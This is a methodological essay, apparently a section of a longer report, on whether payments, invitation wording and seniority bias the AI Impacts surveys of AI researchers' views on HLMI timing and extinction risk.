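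## Experiments with payments, reminders and invitations

Experiments can provide indirect evidence of what non-respondents think, which career records don't show. If organisers send different invitations to randomly chosen groups, opinions should be about the same in each group before the emails go out. If the answers then differ by more than chance, the invitations probably attracted different kinds of people. AI Impacts has tried several payments, logos and affiliations, mainly to get more people to answer, and has published little about whether they changed who answered.

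### The $50 trial

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts put its 20,066 email addresses in random order. It offered the first 1,003 people $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and the next 1,003 nothing. Both groups received an advance notice on 5 October, an invitation on 11 October and a reminder two days later. The paid group had "substantially higher response rates", according to Grace and colleagues, so on 15 October AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

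Neither Grace and colleagues' description of the trial nor AI Impacts' page on the survey gives the two response rates. Each group had about 920 working addresses, enough that a difference between, say, 9% and 6% would be unlikely to arise by chance. Because the assignment was random, it is reasonable to believe that $50 brought in more answers, but we can't tell how many more.

The comparison also lasted only four days. The money may have sped up some responses that would otherwise have come after a later reminder. The unpaid group then received the offer too, so the experiment could not measure what the final response rate would have been without payment.

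Katja Grace also said in an online discussion that AI Impacts tried offering $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". This is weak evidence that larger payments backfire. She gave no rates or group sizes, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) does not mention payments in describing that year's methods. If the groups were small, the result could easily be chance. For example, if $100 really raised the response rate from 9% to 12% and each group had 100 people, the paid group would still have about a one in five chance of showing a lower response rate than the unpaid group. An unexpected email offering $100 might also look like a scam, but a single informal remark can't establish that.

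### How a payment can change who answers

Grace and colleagues estimate that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the $50 payment was equivalent to about $188 an hour. For a doctoral student who earns $20 an hour, $50 is two and a half hours' pay. An industry researcher who earns $400,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year makes $200 an hour, slightly more than the survey paid. The offer also differed between countries, because AI Impacts could only offer a donation in some.

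A payment could therefore make the sample more junior. It could also make the sample's opinions more typical, because it gives people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to answer.

In 2000, Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed leverage-saliency theory, which covers both effects. The leverage of a feature of a survey request, such as its topic, sponsor or payment, is how strongly it pushes a particular person towards or away from taking part. Its saliency is how prominent the organisers make it. The topic of extinction might draw in a worried researcher and put off a sceptic, but it has little effect on either if the email doesn't mention it.

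If the theory is right, payments should increase response most among people who value the money most, and should weaken the link between interest in the topic and taking part.

A higher response rate doesn't show that the second prediction has come true. The table takes the earlier example, in which 25% of the 1,000 researchers are worried, and applies three invented effects of a payment.

| Effect of payment | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | Overall response rate | Reported share worried |
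|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 24% | 12% | 15% | 40% |
| Raises both rates by half | 36% | 18% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Adds 6 points to both rates | 30% | 18% | 21% | 36% |
| Adds 2 points for worried researchers and 8 for others | 26% | 20% | 21.5% | 30% |

The overall response rate is almost the same in the last three rows, but the error in the reported share ranges from 5 to 15 percentage points.

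Making a sample more junior could be an acceptable tradeoff. In the earlier example where seniors were half as likely as juniors to answer, the survey overstated worry by less than 2 points. Either improvement in the last two rows of the table would outweigh an error of that size.

### What randomised studies have found

Doctors are a useful comparison for AI researchers because they are also busy, well-paid professionals. The literature review in *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research* found that payments raised doctors' response rates in 9 of 11 studies. *Does an offer for a free on-line continuing medical education (CME) activity* cites another review in which payments doubled the odds that a doctor would respond, enough to raise a response rate of 10% to about 18%.

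Hawa, Bane and colleagues (2024) ran the closest parallel to the ESPAI trial, reported in *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys*. They emailed an online survey to 21,753 contacts on a list of US neurologists and randomly varied the payment, which they stated in the subject line. The table shows the results after four reminders. The first column of results covers everyone who received the email, and the last two count only respondents who said they were neurologists. Seniority here means years since residency, the period of specialist training.

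| Payment offered | Completed the survey | Neurologists over 20 years past residency | Other neurologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.1% | 19 | 13 |
| $10 | 1.8% | 25 | 22 |
| $20 | 2.1% | 22 | 37 |
| $50 | 2.5% | 34 | 35 |
| $75 | 2.9% | 39 | 45 |

The first $10 raised the completion rate by 0.7 percentage points, and the next $65 raised it by 1.1 points. There is no sign that the largest payment put people off, although Hawa and colleagues did not test $100.

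The number of senior neurologists who responded doubled between the unpaid group and the $75 group, but the number of less senior neurologists more than tripled, so the senior share of respondents fell from 59% to 46%. Leverage-saliency theory predicts this if money matters less to people later in their careers. However, a difference this large could be due to chance, because the unpaid group included only 32 neurologists.

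Hawa and colleagues then offered $75 to everyone who had not completed the survey, much as AI Impacts later extended its $50 offer. By the end, 3.7% of the group first offered nothing had completed it, compared with 4.4% of the group offered $75 from the start. The late offer therefore closed most of the gap in completion. If the same happened in ESPAI, the two trial groups would have ended with similar response rates, and only the answers given before the offer was extended could show the effect of payment.

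*A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation* reports a more direct test of saliency, on 200 emergency physicians who had ignored emails about a survey that promised $200. Of those who received only a posted invitation, 8.8% answered. Adding an unloaded debit card, to make the promised payment more prominent, raised this to 23.3%. Adding a $2 bill instead raised it to 35.6%, although the trial was too small to show that the bill worked better than the card. How and when organisers present money can matter as well as the amount. AI Impacts can't enclose cash because it sends its invitations by email, and Hawa and colleagues considered payment in advance too expensive for a list as long as theirs.

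Older professionals may respond to small gifts as well. *A small unconditional non-financial incentive suggests an increase in survey response rates* (Pit, Hansen and Ewald, 2013) reports a trial in which some of 125 Australian general practitioners, chosen at random, received a pen with their invitation. The trial found signs of a higher response rate among older doctors, but it was small.

These medical studies measured how many people answered, whereas the second prediction is about whether payment makes respondents' opinions more typical. Groves, Singer and Corning tested a version of this prediction when they introduced their theory. They found that payment increased participation less among people who were already active in their communities, and so had another reason to take part.

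Grace and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ioana Marinescu and colleagues on online reviews of employers. In one experiment, the researchers let some participants choose whether to review their employer and required others to do so. Ratings differed between the voluntary and required reviews, and relatively high payments reduced the difference. The required reviews showed what everyone thought, which is information ESPAI lacks. The experiment shows that payments can reduce this kind of bias, but its participants were online workers reviewing their own jobs, so it doesn't establish how much $50 reduces the bias among AI researchers.

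One change in ESPAI's results fits the second prediction. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, when AI Impacts offered everyone $50. This is weak evidence, because the list of venues, the length of the survey period and the share of people who left early also changed.

Payment can also introduce bias. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, offered AI researchers payment for interviews in an invitation that did not mention AI safety. Usually fewer than 5% of the researchers from NeurIPS and ICML replied, and Gates thought those who did were disproportionately sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the money. This was only Gates's impression, and an interview requires more of people than a short survey does.

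### What the invitation revealed

In 2023, AI Impacts described the survey's topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In the theory's terms, it kept the saliency of risk low so that researchers' views on risk would have less influence on whether they took part. The advance notice invited questions, and the organisers discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back.

A neutral topic can't remove every connection between researchers' opinions and whether they respond. Researchers who often think about the long-term future of AI may find "the future of AI progress" more interesting than colleagues who rarely do. If they are also more worried, or expect HLMI sooner, the survey will still be biased.

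The emails also named some of the organisers and their institutions (AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn) and linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts argues that the linked documents do not put extinction in the foreground. This is a fair description of the 2016 paper's abstract, which is about timing, but less so of the page on the 2022 survey. The second point in that page's summary of results is the 5% median for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Further down, the page lists press coverage, including a New York Times article called "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". AI Impacts does not report how many people followed the link and read as far as the summary, but those who did would have learned that the survey asked about extinction.

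In 2022, AI Impacts sent invitations with different logos and affiliations. One of the logos belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but without a sensible pattern. Oxford's name did especially well on its own but especially badly when combined with its Future of Humanity Institute. Grace stresses that this was not a careful experiment, since she sent small batches one after another and changed other parts of the invitation as she went.

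Similar response rates are only partly reassuring, because a logo can change which researchers answer without changing how many do. Suppose 25% of researchers are worried, and that worried researchers and the others both respond at a rate of 9% when the invitation has no logo. A MIRI logo might raise the rate among worried researchers to 15% and lower it among the others to 7%. The overall response rate would still be 9%, but the worried share of respondents would rise from 25% to 42%. To rule this out, AI Impacts would need to compare the answers from researchers who saw each logo, but it has published only the response rates.

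A factorial experiment, in which organisers send each combination of features to a random group, would separate the effects of different parts of an invitation. *Incentive and Reminder Strategies to Improve Response Rate for Internet-Based Physician Surveys* (Cook, Wittich and colleagues, 2016) used this design to test a non-cash incentive and reminders sent by post on 3,966 physicians. AI Impacts could test logos and payments the same way, provided it fixed the groups in advance.

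### Comparing early and late respondents

The response rate for AI Impacts' 2022 survey rose from 8% or 9% after the first invitation to about 17% after several reminders. Roughly half of the answers came from people who did not respond at first, though some of them might have answered without a reminder.

Researchers can look for nonresponse bias by comparing early respondents with those who answer only after several reminders. These late respondents almost didn't answer, so their opinions may resemble those of people who never did. If worry is less common among late respondents than early ones, it is probably less common still among non-respondents.

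In the running example, suppose 75 of the 150 answers arrive before the first reminder and 75 after it. If 36 of the early respondents are worried (48%) and 24 of the late ones are (32%), the survey's overall figure is 40%. If non-respondents are worried at the same rate as late respondents, the estimate for all 1,000 researchers falls to about 33%.

Finding no difference between early and late respondents is less informative. Suppose 25% of researchers are worried, and they are twice as likely as the others to answer the first invitation, and also twice as likely to answer after a reminder. Then 40% of both early and late respondents will be worried, and comparing the two groups will not reveal the bias. Late respondents may also have been travelling, in which case we learn little from them about people who dislike the survey.

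Analysts can partly check whether late respondents resemble non-respondents. *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research* compared doctors who answered before and after follow-up telephone calls on characteristics such as age and years since residency. It also used a public register to compare respondents with non-respondents. AI Impacts could make a similar check using citations. If late respondents were more highly cited than early ones, they would at least resemble non-respondents in that respect.

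Grace and colleagues do not list a comparison of early and late responses among their checks for participation bias, and no other survey of AI researchers appears to have published one. The comparison would need only the time of each response and the answers that AI Impacts already has.

### The analysis that would test the payment effect

No published result appears to split the effect of ESPAI's payments by seniority or by opinion. To test for a difference by seniority, analysts could look up the citation counts of everyone in the paid and unpaid groups, including people who did not answer. They could then check whether the gap in response rates between the groups was smaller among highly cited researchers.

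The opinions of non-respondents are unknown, so the second analysis would compare the answers of the paid and unpaid groups. If the paid respondents were less worried, that would suggest that payment brought in people who were less worried and that the unpaid sample was biased towards worry. The analysis should use only answers from before 15 October, when AI Impacts offered payment to the unpaid group too.

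The 2023 trial is probably too small for either analysis to be conclusive. If the response rates after four days were 9% and 6%, about 83 people in the paid group and 55 in the unpaid group answered. The difference between the two groups' shares of worried researchers would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. If a fifth of the invited authors were highly cited, perhaps about ten of them in each group would have answered.

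A future survey could run a larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of worried respondents from 40% to 30%, it would need about 350 responses from each group. If 15% of one group and 10% of the other responded, it would have to invite about 5,900 people, less than a third of ESPAI's recent lists.

AI Impacts has also suggested paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect on the results. It could, for example, offer $500 to 500 randomly chosen researchers. If 40% of them answered, the payments would total $100,000, as much as paying $50 each to 2,000 people. The 200 answers would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the other 60% would still be missing. But if the 200 answers matched those of people offered $50, it would be harder to argue that the main survey had missed a large group of unconcerned researchers.

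## Whether researchers worried about AI answer more often

Critics of ESPAI suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to take the survey. Scientific American suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. Katja Grace announced that survey's results in an online post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), where a commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had.

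In a 2022 discussion of that year's results, *2022 ai expert survey results*, one of the survey's organisers wrote that they had no data on selection bias and that it was hard to think of a good way to measure it. AI Impacts has since collected several checks, most of which rely on people who at least opened the survey.

### People who opened the survey and left

In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey (15%) left without answering anything. Some of them may be the unworried researchers whom critics think are missing. AI Impacts replies that these people could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and that only the third page mentions human extinction. Many of them probably left before reaching that page.

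The 566 people who opened the survey but did not answer the question on the overall impact of HLMI are also too few to change the results much. According to Grace and colleagues, 58% of the 2,704 people who did answer gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median among all 3,270 would still be 5% if at least one in eight of the 566 would also have said 5% or more. If none of them would have, the median would fall just below 5%, and the share giving at least a 10% chance would fall from 38% to 31%.

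### Skipped questions and early exits

About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, which AI Impacts takes to mean that they saw the last question. Grace and colleagues report that, excluding demographic, free-response and conditional questions, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, which 90% answered, was about when AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher, not about risk.

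Everyone who saw the question on the overall impact of HLMI answered it, but probably only because it was mandatory. The extinction questions are a better test because they were optional and came near the end. They received 2,637 valid answers, and 2,650 people finished the survey, so hardly anyone who got that far skipped them.

Researchers might also have quit the survey in protest because it seemed too focused on extinction. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

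AI Impacts then calculates a worst case, in which the 5% who left early were the least concerned people in the survey and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. If 100 people start the survey, ranked from least to most concerned, the median is roughly the 50th person's answer. If the five least concerned leave, that person becomes the 45th of the 95 who remain. If nearly five more skip the extinction question, that person is about 40th of the 90 who answer it.

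| Question | Missing, out of 100 | True middle person's place among those who answered | Percentile | Answer at that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact of HLMI | 5 | 45th of 95 | about 47.5th | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | nearly 10 | 40th of 90 | about 45th | 5% |

The median is therefore 5% for both questions even in the worst case. The second row makes a more extreme assumption than necessary, because only about 5% of the people who started the survey lack an answer to the extinction question. If all of them were unworried, the share who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance would fall from 47% to 45%. Early exits and skipped questions can't explain the 2023 results.

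The same defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished the survey. Of the 738 people who started, 179 (about 24%) did not answer the question on overall impact. If all 179 had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the share who put it at 10% or higher would have been 36% instead of 48%.

The 2022 median would also be close to falling. In 2023, about 20% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%. If the same share did so in 2022, 68% of those who answered gave at least 5%, and they would make up 51% of all 738 people, barely enough to keep the median at 5%. This worst case is unlikely, since people also abandon surveys because they are bored or busy, but the 2022 completion figures don't rule it out.

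### People who never opened the survey

AI Impacts doubts that many researchers avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction. It reasons that if many had, others would have left when they reached those questions, but few did.

This argument is fair for researchers who strongly object to the topic, but it applies less to those who are indifferent. A researcher who finds the future of AI dull can delete the email and never start the survey. Those who do start have already decided to give it some time, and in 2023 they also expected $50 for it. The share who finished rose sharply in the year that AI Impacts began offering payment to everyone, so the high completion rate may partly reflect the money.

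Completion rates cover only people who opened a survey, and more than 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the 2023 survey. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to open it, they would be overrepresented even if everyone who opened it answered every question.

The only direct evidence from people who declined is the 2024 poll of 12. AI Impacts reports that two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts takes this to suggest that opinion might explain about 10% of non-response, though it thinks even that is unlikely.

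If 10% of non-respondents in 2023 were unworried people who objected to the survey, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would be 35% instead of 38%. But with only two objectors among 12 people, the true share of objectors could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, even if the 12 were a random sample. If it were 48%, the 38% would fall to 23%.

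### Whether people recognised the organisers

The invitation did not mention risk, but researchers who knew of AI Impacts or its earlier surveys could have guessed that the survey would cover it. AI Impacts doubts that many did. In 2024, four respondents mentioned Grace's first name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. In 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5%.

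If recognising the organisers made the sample more worried, the effect should be largest among the people most likely to know them. AI Impacts expected these to include researchers who did their undergraduate degree in the United States. Grace and colleagues found the opposite in 2023. The median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was 10% among people who studied in Asia and 5% among those who studied in North America or Europe.

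This makes it unlikely that recognition accounts for most of the reported worry, but a smaller effect is still possible. Researchers in different regions may disagree about AI for other reasons, and two groups with the same median of 5% can differ in how many members are very worried. AI Impacts also found that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to take part, and the regional gap suggests that their underrepresentation lowers the reported risk.

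### How much respondents had thought about AI's effects

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, on a five-point scale from "very little" to "a great deal", with the topic having been a particular interest given as an example of "a great deal". Grace and colleagues report that 10.3% chose "a great deal". When asked how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive, 7.6% gave that answer.

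AI Impacts accepts that people who work on reducing existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take the survey. A few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But almost everyone who does this work would presumably say that they had thought about the topic a great deal, so they can't make up much more than 10.3% of respondents.

This limits the influence of people who have thought a great deal about the topic, even if they are heavily over-represented. If they are three times as likely to answer as other researchers, they would make up just under 4% of those invited. If 80% of them are worried, compared with 35% of everyone else, the survey would show about 40% of researchers worried when the true share is about 37%.

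However, the 10.3% leaves out people who had thought "a lot", which the questionnaire described as enough to have their own views. Grace and colleagues count 1,113 people (about 40% of respondents) who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", and 621 (about 22%) who had thought "a little" or "very little". If these counts are right, people with a developed interest in the topic were a large minority of respondents, although dedicated safety researchers were a small one.

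AI Impacts therefore looked separately at respondents who had thought about the topic "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. So the 5% median is not due to people with a strong interest in AI risk.

This check is more useful than the completion rates because it concerns people's motives for taking part. Someone who has barely thought about AI risk is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. But the check doesn't show how researchers who had thought equally little about the risk and ignored the email would have answered. People can be gloomy or hopeful about technology without having thought much about superhuman machines, and that attitude might affect whether they open an email about "the future of AI progress". If 20% of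 researchers who had thought little about the risk were worried, and they were twice as likely to answer as the rest of that group, 33% of the group's respondents would be worried.

### Two sets of figures that conflict

Grace and colleagues also compare answers to the question on the overall impact of HLMI from people who had thought more and less about the subject. One table gives the share of each group that put the chance of an outcome above 10%, and another gives the medians. As labelled, the two tables can't both be right.

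| | Thought less | Thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |

If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, but the table of medians lists it as 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict too. The median can't be 10% in a group where 68% answered above 10%, or 15% in a group where only 41% did.

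The shares also conflict with the survey's overall result. They imply that about 1,001 people in the two groups gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the whole survey, only about 1,027 people gave it 10% or more. That would leave about 26 of the roughly 970 respondents in neither group, or less than 3%. It is hard to believe that people who had thought a moderate amount were so much less worried than both those who had thought less and those who had thought more.

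The table of shares is therefore more likely to be wrong than the table of medians. A mix-up of its columns would not explain the problem, because swapping them makes the figures consistent for extremely good outcomes but not for extremely bad ones. The counts of 621 and 1,113 come from the same table, so they may also be unreliable. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, and it would be safer to recalculate the 71% from them before quoting it.

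### Does thinking about AI risk make people worried?

Answers to the separate extinction questions also suggest that people who have thought more are more worried. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 5% among those who had thought little.

Thinking about the topic may have caused the extra worry. A researcher might read the arguments for extinction risk, find them stronger than expected and raise their estimate from 5% to 10%. But the worry may also have come first, since someone who already finds AI frightening has more reason to read about it than a colleague who dismisses the risk. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of selection could explain the association. Jobs could also contribute, since worried people may choose to work on AI safety and then think about risk every day.

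Nonresponse can add to the association between thinking a lot about AI and worrying about it. If researchers who have thought a lot about AI respond out of interest, whatever their opinion, and those who have thought little respond mostly for the money, the survey would represent both groups fairly well. But if worried researchers are more likely to respond than unworried ones mainly among those who have thought a lot, the survey would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

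If researchers who have thought more about the topic are both more worried and more likely to answer, the survey overstates the average researcher's worry, whether the thinking caused the worry or the worry caused the thinking. The direction of causation does matter to anyone who wants to treat the more thoughtful group's answers as better informed. Following the same researchers over several years could help determine it by showing whether their estimates rose after they started thinking about the topic or were already high.

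### The dispute over the selection ratio

In the discussion under Grace's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked lilly to estimate how large the bias could be and offered an example in which worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. By his rough estimate, the share who gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome a 10% chance would then be 20% instead of 40%. He considered that a significant revision, but probably comparable to other sources of error in the survey.

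Christiano thought a ratio of 3 implausible and said that even 2 would surprise him. The survey was described as being about progress in AI, and he saw no obvious reason for opinions about risk to have a huge effect on who answered it. The largest differences he noted between career groups, such as academia and industry or junior and senior authors, were a factor of about 1.5. He expected any effect of opinion to be of similar size and possibly in either direction, so the true share might be 30% or 50%.

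He added that a ratio of 2 would imply "a very serious piranha problem". The piranha problem is the statistical argument that many large, independent effects on the same outcome can't coexist, just as many piranhas can't share a tank without eating one another. If five unrelated traits each doubled the chance of answering, a researcher with all five would be 32 times as likely to answer as one with none, for example 96% compared with 3%. The argument is a good reason to doubt that every plausible trait has a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from one of them, and interest in a survey's subject is a more likely candidate than most.

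The career differences are also an imperfect guide. Working in industry has no necessary connection with the survey's topic, whereas opinions about AI do. On the other hand, if the invitation hides the questions about risk, worry can affect participation mainly through a general interest in the future of AI, and this weakens its effect. Suppose a share a of worried researchers and a share b of the others have that interest, and interested people are m times as likely to answer as uninterested ones. The selection ratio for worry is then

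k = [1 + a(m − 1)] / [1 + b(m − 1)]

| Interested, among worried researchers | Interested, among others | How many times as likely interested people are to answer | Selection ratio for worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 30% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 30% | 6 | 2.0 |

These inputs are invented, but they show that a ratio of 2 requires both a large difference in interest and a very strong effect of interest on answering. The ratio cannot exceed a/b, however strong that effect is. This supports Christiano's view, provided few people guessed what the survey would ask.

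The critics' case is therefore stronger if many people did guess. lilly argued that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to know of the earlier AI Impacts survey, and researchers worried about AI may have been especially keen to take part in the next one. lilly also cited a computer science professor, sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, who thought the results didn't match the views of friends and colleagues. Grace had asked why such impressions should be less biased than the survey. A professor's acquaintances are a small and unrepresentative group, and people may not mention a 10% chance of extinction in conversation even if they would report it in a questionnaire.

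Neither side had a measurement of the ratio. Indirect evidence suggests that 3 is too high for 2023, but 1.5 would fit everything AI Impacts has reported, and 2 is hard to exclude. With a ratio of 1.5, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would be 29% instead of the reported 38%, and with a ratio of 2 it would be 23%.

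## How junior and senior researchers' answers differ

Junior researchers make up a larger share of ESPAI's respondents than of its invitation list, but this changes the results only if junior and senior researchers answer differently. Checking whether they do is easier than checking whether worried people are more likely to respond, because it requires only respondents' answers.

Grace and colleagues grouped respondents to the 2023 survey by three measures of seniority. They calculated the share of each group who gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. Here, "concerned" refers to these researchers, while "worried" in earlier examples referred to those who gave at least 10%. Among all respondents, 57.8% were concerned.

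| Measure of seniority | Lowest cut-off | Middle cut-off | Highest cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 62.3% (100+) | 59.0% (1,000+) | 56.3% (10,000+) |
| Start of PhD | 58.8% (by 2018) | 58.5% (by 2013) | 54.7% (by 2003) |
| Years in current field | 54.4% (5+) | 51.4% (10+) | 48.0% (20+) |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on these answers. This is fair for citations, since respondents with at least 10,000 were within 2 points of the whole sample and those with at least 100 were more concerned than average. The PhD figures barely changed until the oldest group, which was 3 points below the sample. But concern fell at each cut-off for years in the field, and respondents with at least 20 years were 10 points below the sample.

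That last group is also the only one in the table in which fewer than half were concerned. Its median must therefore be below 5%, so the survey's best-known figure would have been lower if only this group had answered, though the table doesn't show by how much.

Comparing the groups at a single threshold can also hide differences in how many researchers give higher estimates. For example, 58% of both junior and senior researchers could put the risk at 5% or more, even if a quarter of the junior researchers and a tenth of the senior ones put it at 25% or more.

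### Separating the overlapping groups

The groups in the table overlap, so the three falling figures in the last row are not independent evidence. Someone with 25 years in the field counts towards all three. The overlap also makes the difference between newcomers and veterans look smaller than it is, because the 57.8% for all respondents includes the veterans.

We can separate the groups if we know how large they are. Suppose a share A of respondents have at least 5 years in the field and a share B have at least 10, and that a and b are the concerned shares of those two groups. The concerned share among people with 5 to 9 years is then

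(A × a − B × b) / (A − B)

Grace and colleagues do not give the group sizes, so the shares of respondents in the next table are assumptions. The only guide to the real shares is that the median respondent had worked in their area for 5 years, which suggests that about half had at least that much experience.

| Years in field | Assumed share of respondents | Concerned | Citations | Assumed share of respondents | Concerned |
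|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 50% | 61% | Under 100 | 50% | 53% |
| 5–9 | 25% | 57% | 100–999 | 36% | 64% |
| 10–19 | 20% | 52% | 1,000–9,999 | 12% | 59% |
| 20 or more | 5% | 48% | 10,000 or more | 2% | 56% |

On these assumptions, newcomers to a field are 13 points more concerned than veterans, but researchers with the fewest citations are the least concerned. The assumed shares don't affect the direction of either result. People with at least 100 citations are above the overall figure, so those with fewer must be below it. Veterans are below the overall figure, so newcomers must be above it.

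This combination is strange because most people with few citations are presumably also fairly new. It could be real if newcomers who already have many citations are unusually concerned, or if veterans with few citations are unusually unconcerned. But the figures could also come from small groups and be partly noise.

### How many people the comparison rests on

The same paper's charts of HLMI forecasts by seniority give some indication of the group sizes, because they list the number of people included. Of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, the chart for citations covers only 229 and the chart for time in the field covers only 208.

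The first number is about 13% of the 1,714. Grace and colleagues looked up public records for 369 respondents, also about 13% of the sample, to compare them with non-respondents. The citation figures therefore probably come from those 369 people, and the PhD figures may too. If the table of concerned researchers has the same coverage as the charts, its citation figures describe about 360 people and its years-in-field figures about 330. The overall figure of 57.8% would still describe all 2,704 people who answered the question.

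The next table shows 95% intervals for the years-in-field figures in both cases, using the same assumed shares as before except for the smallest group. Five per cent of 330 would be 16 or 17 people, but a group needs at least 25 people for a share to round to 48.0%.

| Years in field | Concerned | Interval if the table covers 2,704 people | Interval if it covers about 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 54.4% | 52% to 57% | 47% to 62% |
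| 10 or more | 51.4% | 48% to 55% | 41% to 62% |
| 20 or more | 48.0% | 40% to 56% | 28% to 68% |

If the table covers everyone, all three intervals lie below 57.8%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But if it covers about 330 people, the intervals all include 57.8%, and there may be no difference. Grace and colleagues also tried three measures of seniority, which made it more likely that a pattern would appear by chance.

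An analyst could determine how junior and senior researchers' answers differ by using the anonymised answers that Grace and colleagues published, if the file includes each respondent's years in the field. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a new analysis of these data by Tom Adamczewski and open-source code that others can use for their own analyses.

Other surveys could show whether the pattern recurs, but none has many very experienced researchers. If 5% of respondents have at least 20 years in their field, the 2016 ESPAI had about 18 such people, the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues about 26, the 2022 ESPAI about 37 and the 2024 ESPAI about 79. The largest of these groups would still have a margin of error of 11 points. Pooling all four ESPAI rounds would reduce it to about 6 points, or slightly more if some people answered more than once.

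### Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive

Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. With so few respondents, though, only a large difference would have been significant.

To estimate how large, we need to know how much individual forecasts vary. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts of people who named the year in which they expected a 50% chance of HLMI. They used a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme answers. It fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 years. The comparison involved 875 people in 2023 and, if half of that year's respondents received this version, about 230 in 2022. The spread of individual answers is then roughly

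2.5 / √(1/875 + 1/230) ≈ 34 years

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With group sizes n_1 and n_2, this means

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × 34 × √(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)

| Comparison | People in each group | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| More cited half with less cited half | 120 and 109 | about 13 years |
| Most cited quarter with least cited quarter | 57 and 53 | about 18 years |
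| Half with more time in the field with half with less | 107 and 101 | about 13 years |
| Quarter with most time in the field with quarter with least | 59 and 65 | about 17 years |

These figures are rough because the seniority charts also include people who gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers may vary more or less than the other respondents'. But the figures suggest that Grace and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of ten years. If the most cited quarter expected HLMI 11 years later than the least cited quarter, comparing the two groups would have shown a significant difference only about 40% of the time.

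A difference of that size would still have little effect on the published date of 2047. Suppose that authors with at least 1,000 citations expect HLMI 11 years later than everyone else, and that they make up 20% of the people invited but 14% of respondents. Weighting them at 20% would make the date later by about 6% of 11 years, or eight months.

### Reweighting by seniority

The same reasoning applies to concern. If a senior group makes up a share W of the people invited and a share w of respondents, reweighting changes the overall result by

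(W − w) × (s − r)

where s is the share of the senior group who are concerned and r is the share of everyone else. The correction is large only if the group is badly under-represented and also has very different opinions.

The table applies this to the 57.8%, using assumed shares of people invited. The first row assumes that highly cited authors were 20% of those invited. They answered at 69% of the overall rate, which would make them 13.8% of respondents. In the other two rows, the shares of respondents are also assumed.

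| Senior group | Share of people invited | Share of respondents | Concerned, senior group | Concerned, everyone else | Change in overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000+ citations | 20% | 13.8% | 59.0% | 57.6% | +0.1 points |
| 20+ years in field | 10% | 5% | 48.0% | 58.3% | −0.5 points |
| 5+ years in field | 60% | 50% | 54.4% | 61.2% | −0.7 points |

Correcting for citations slightly raises the share of concerned researchers, though critics who consider the sample too junior might expect it to fall. Correcting for years in the field lowers the share by less than one percentage point, even if veterans were only half as common among respondents as on the invitation list. People with at least 20 years in the field would have to make up 81% of the invitation list for the overall share to fall below 50%.

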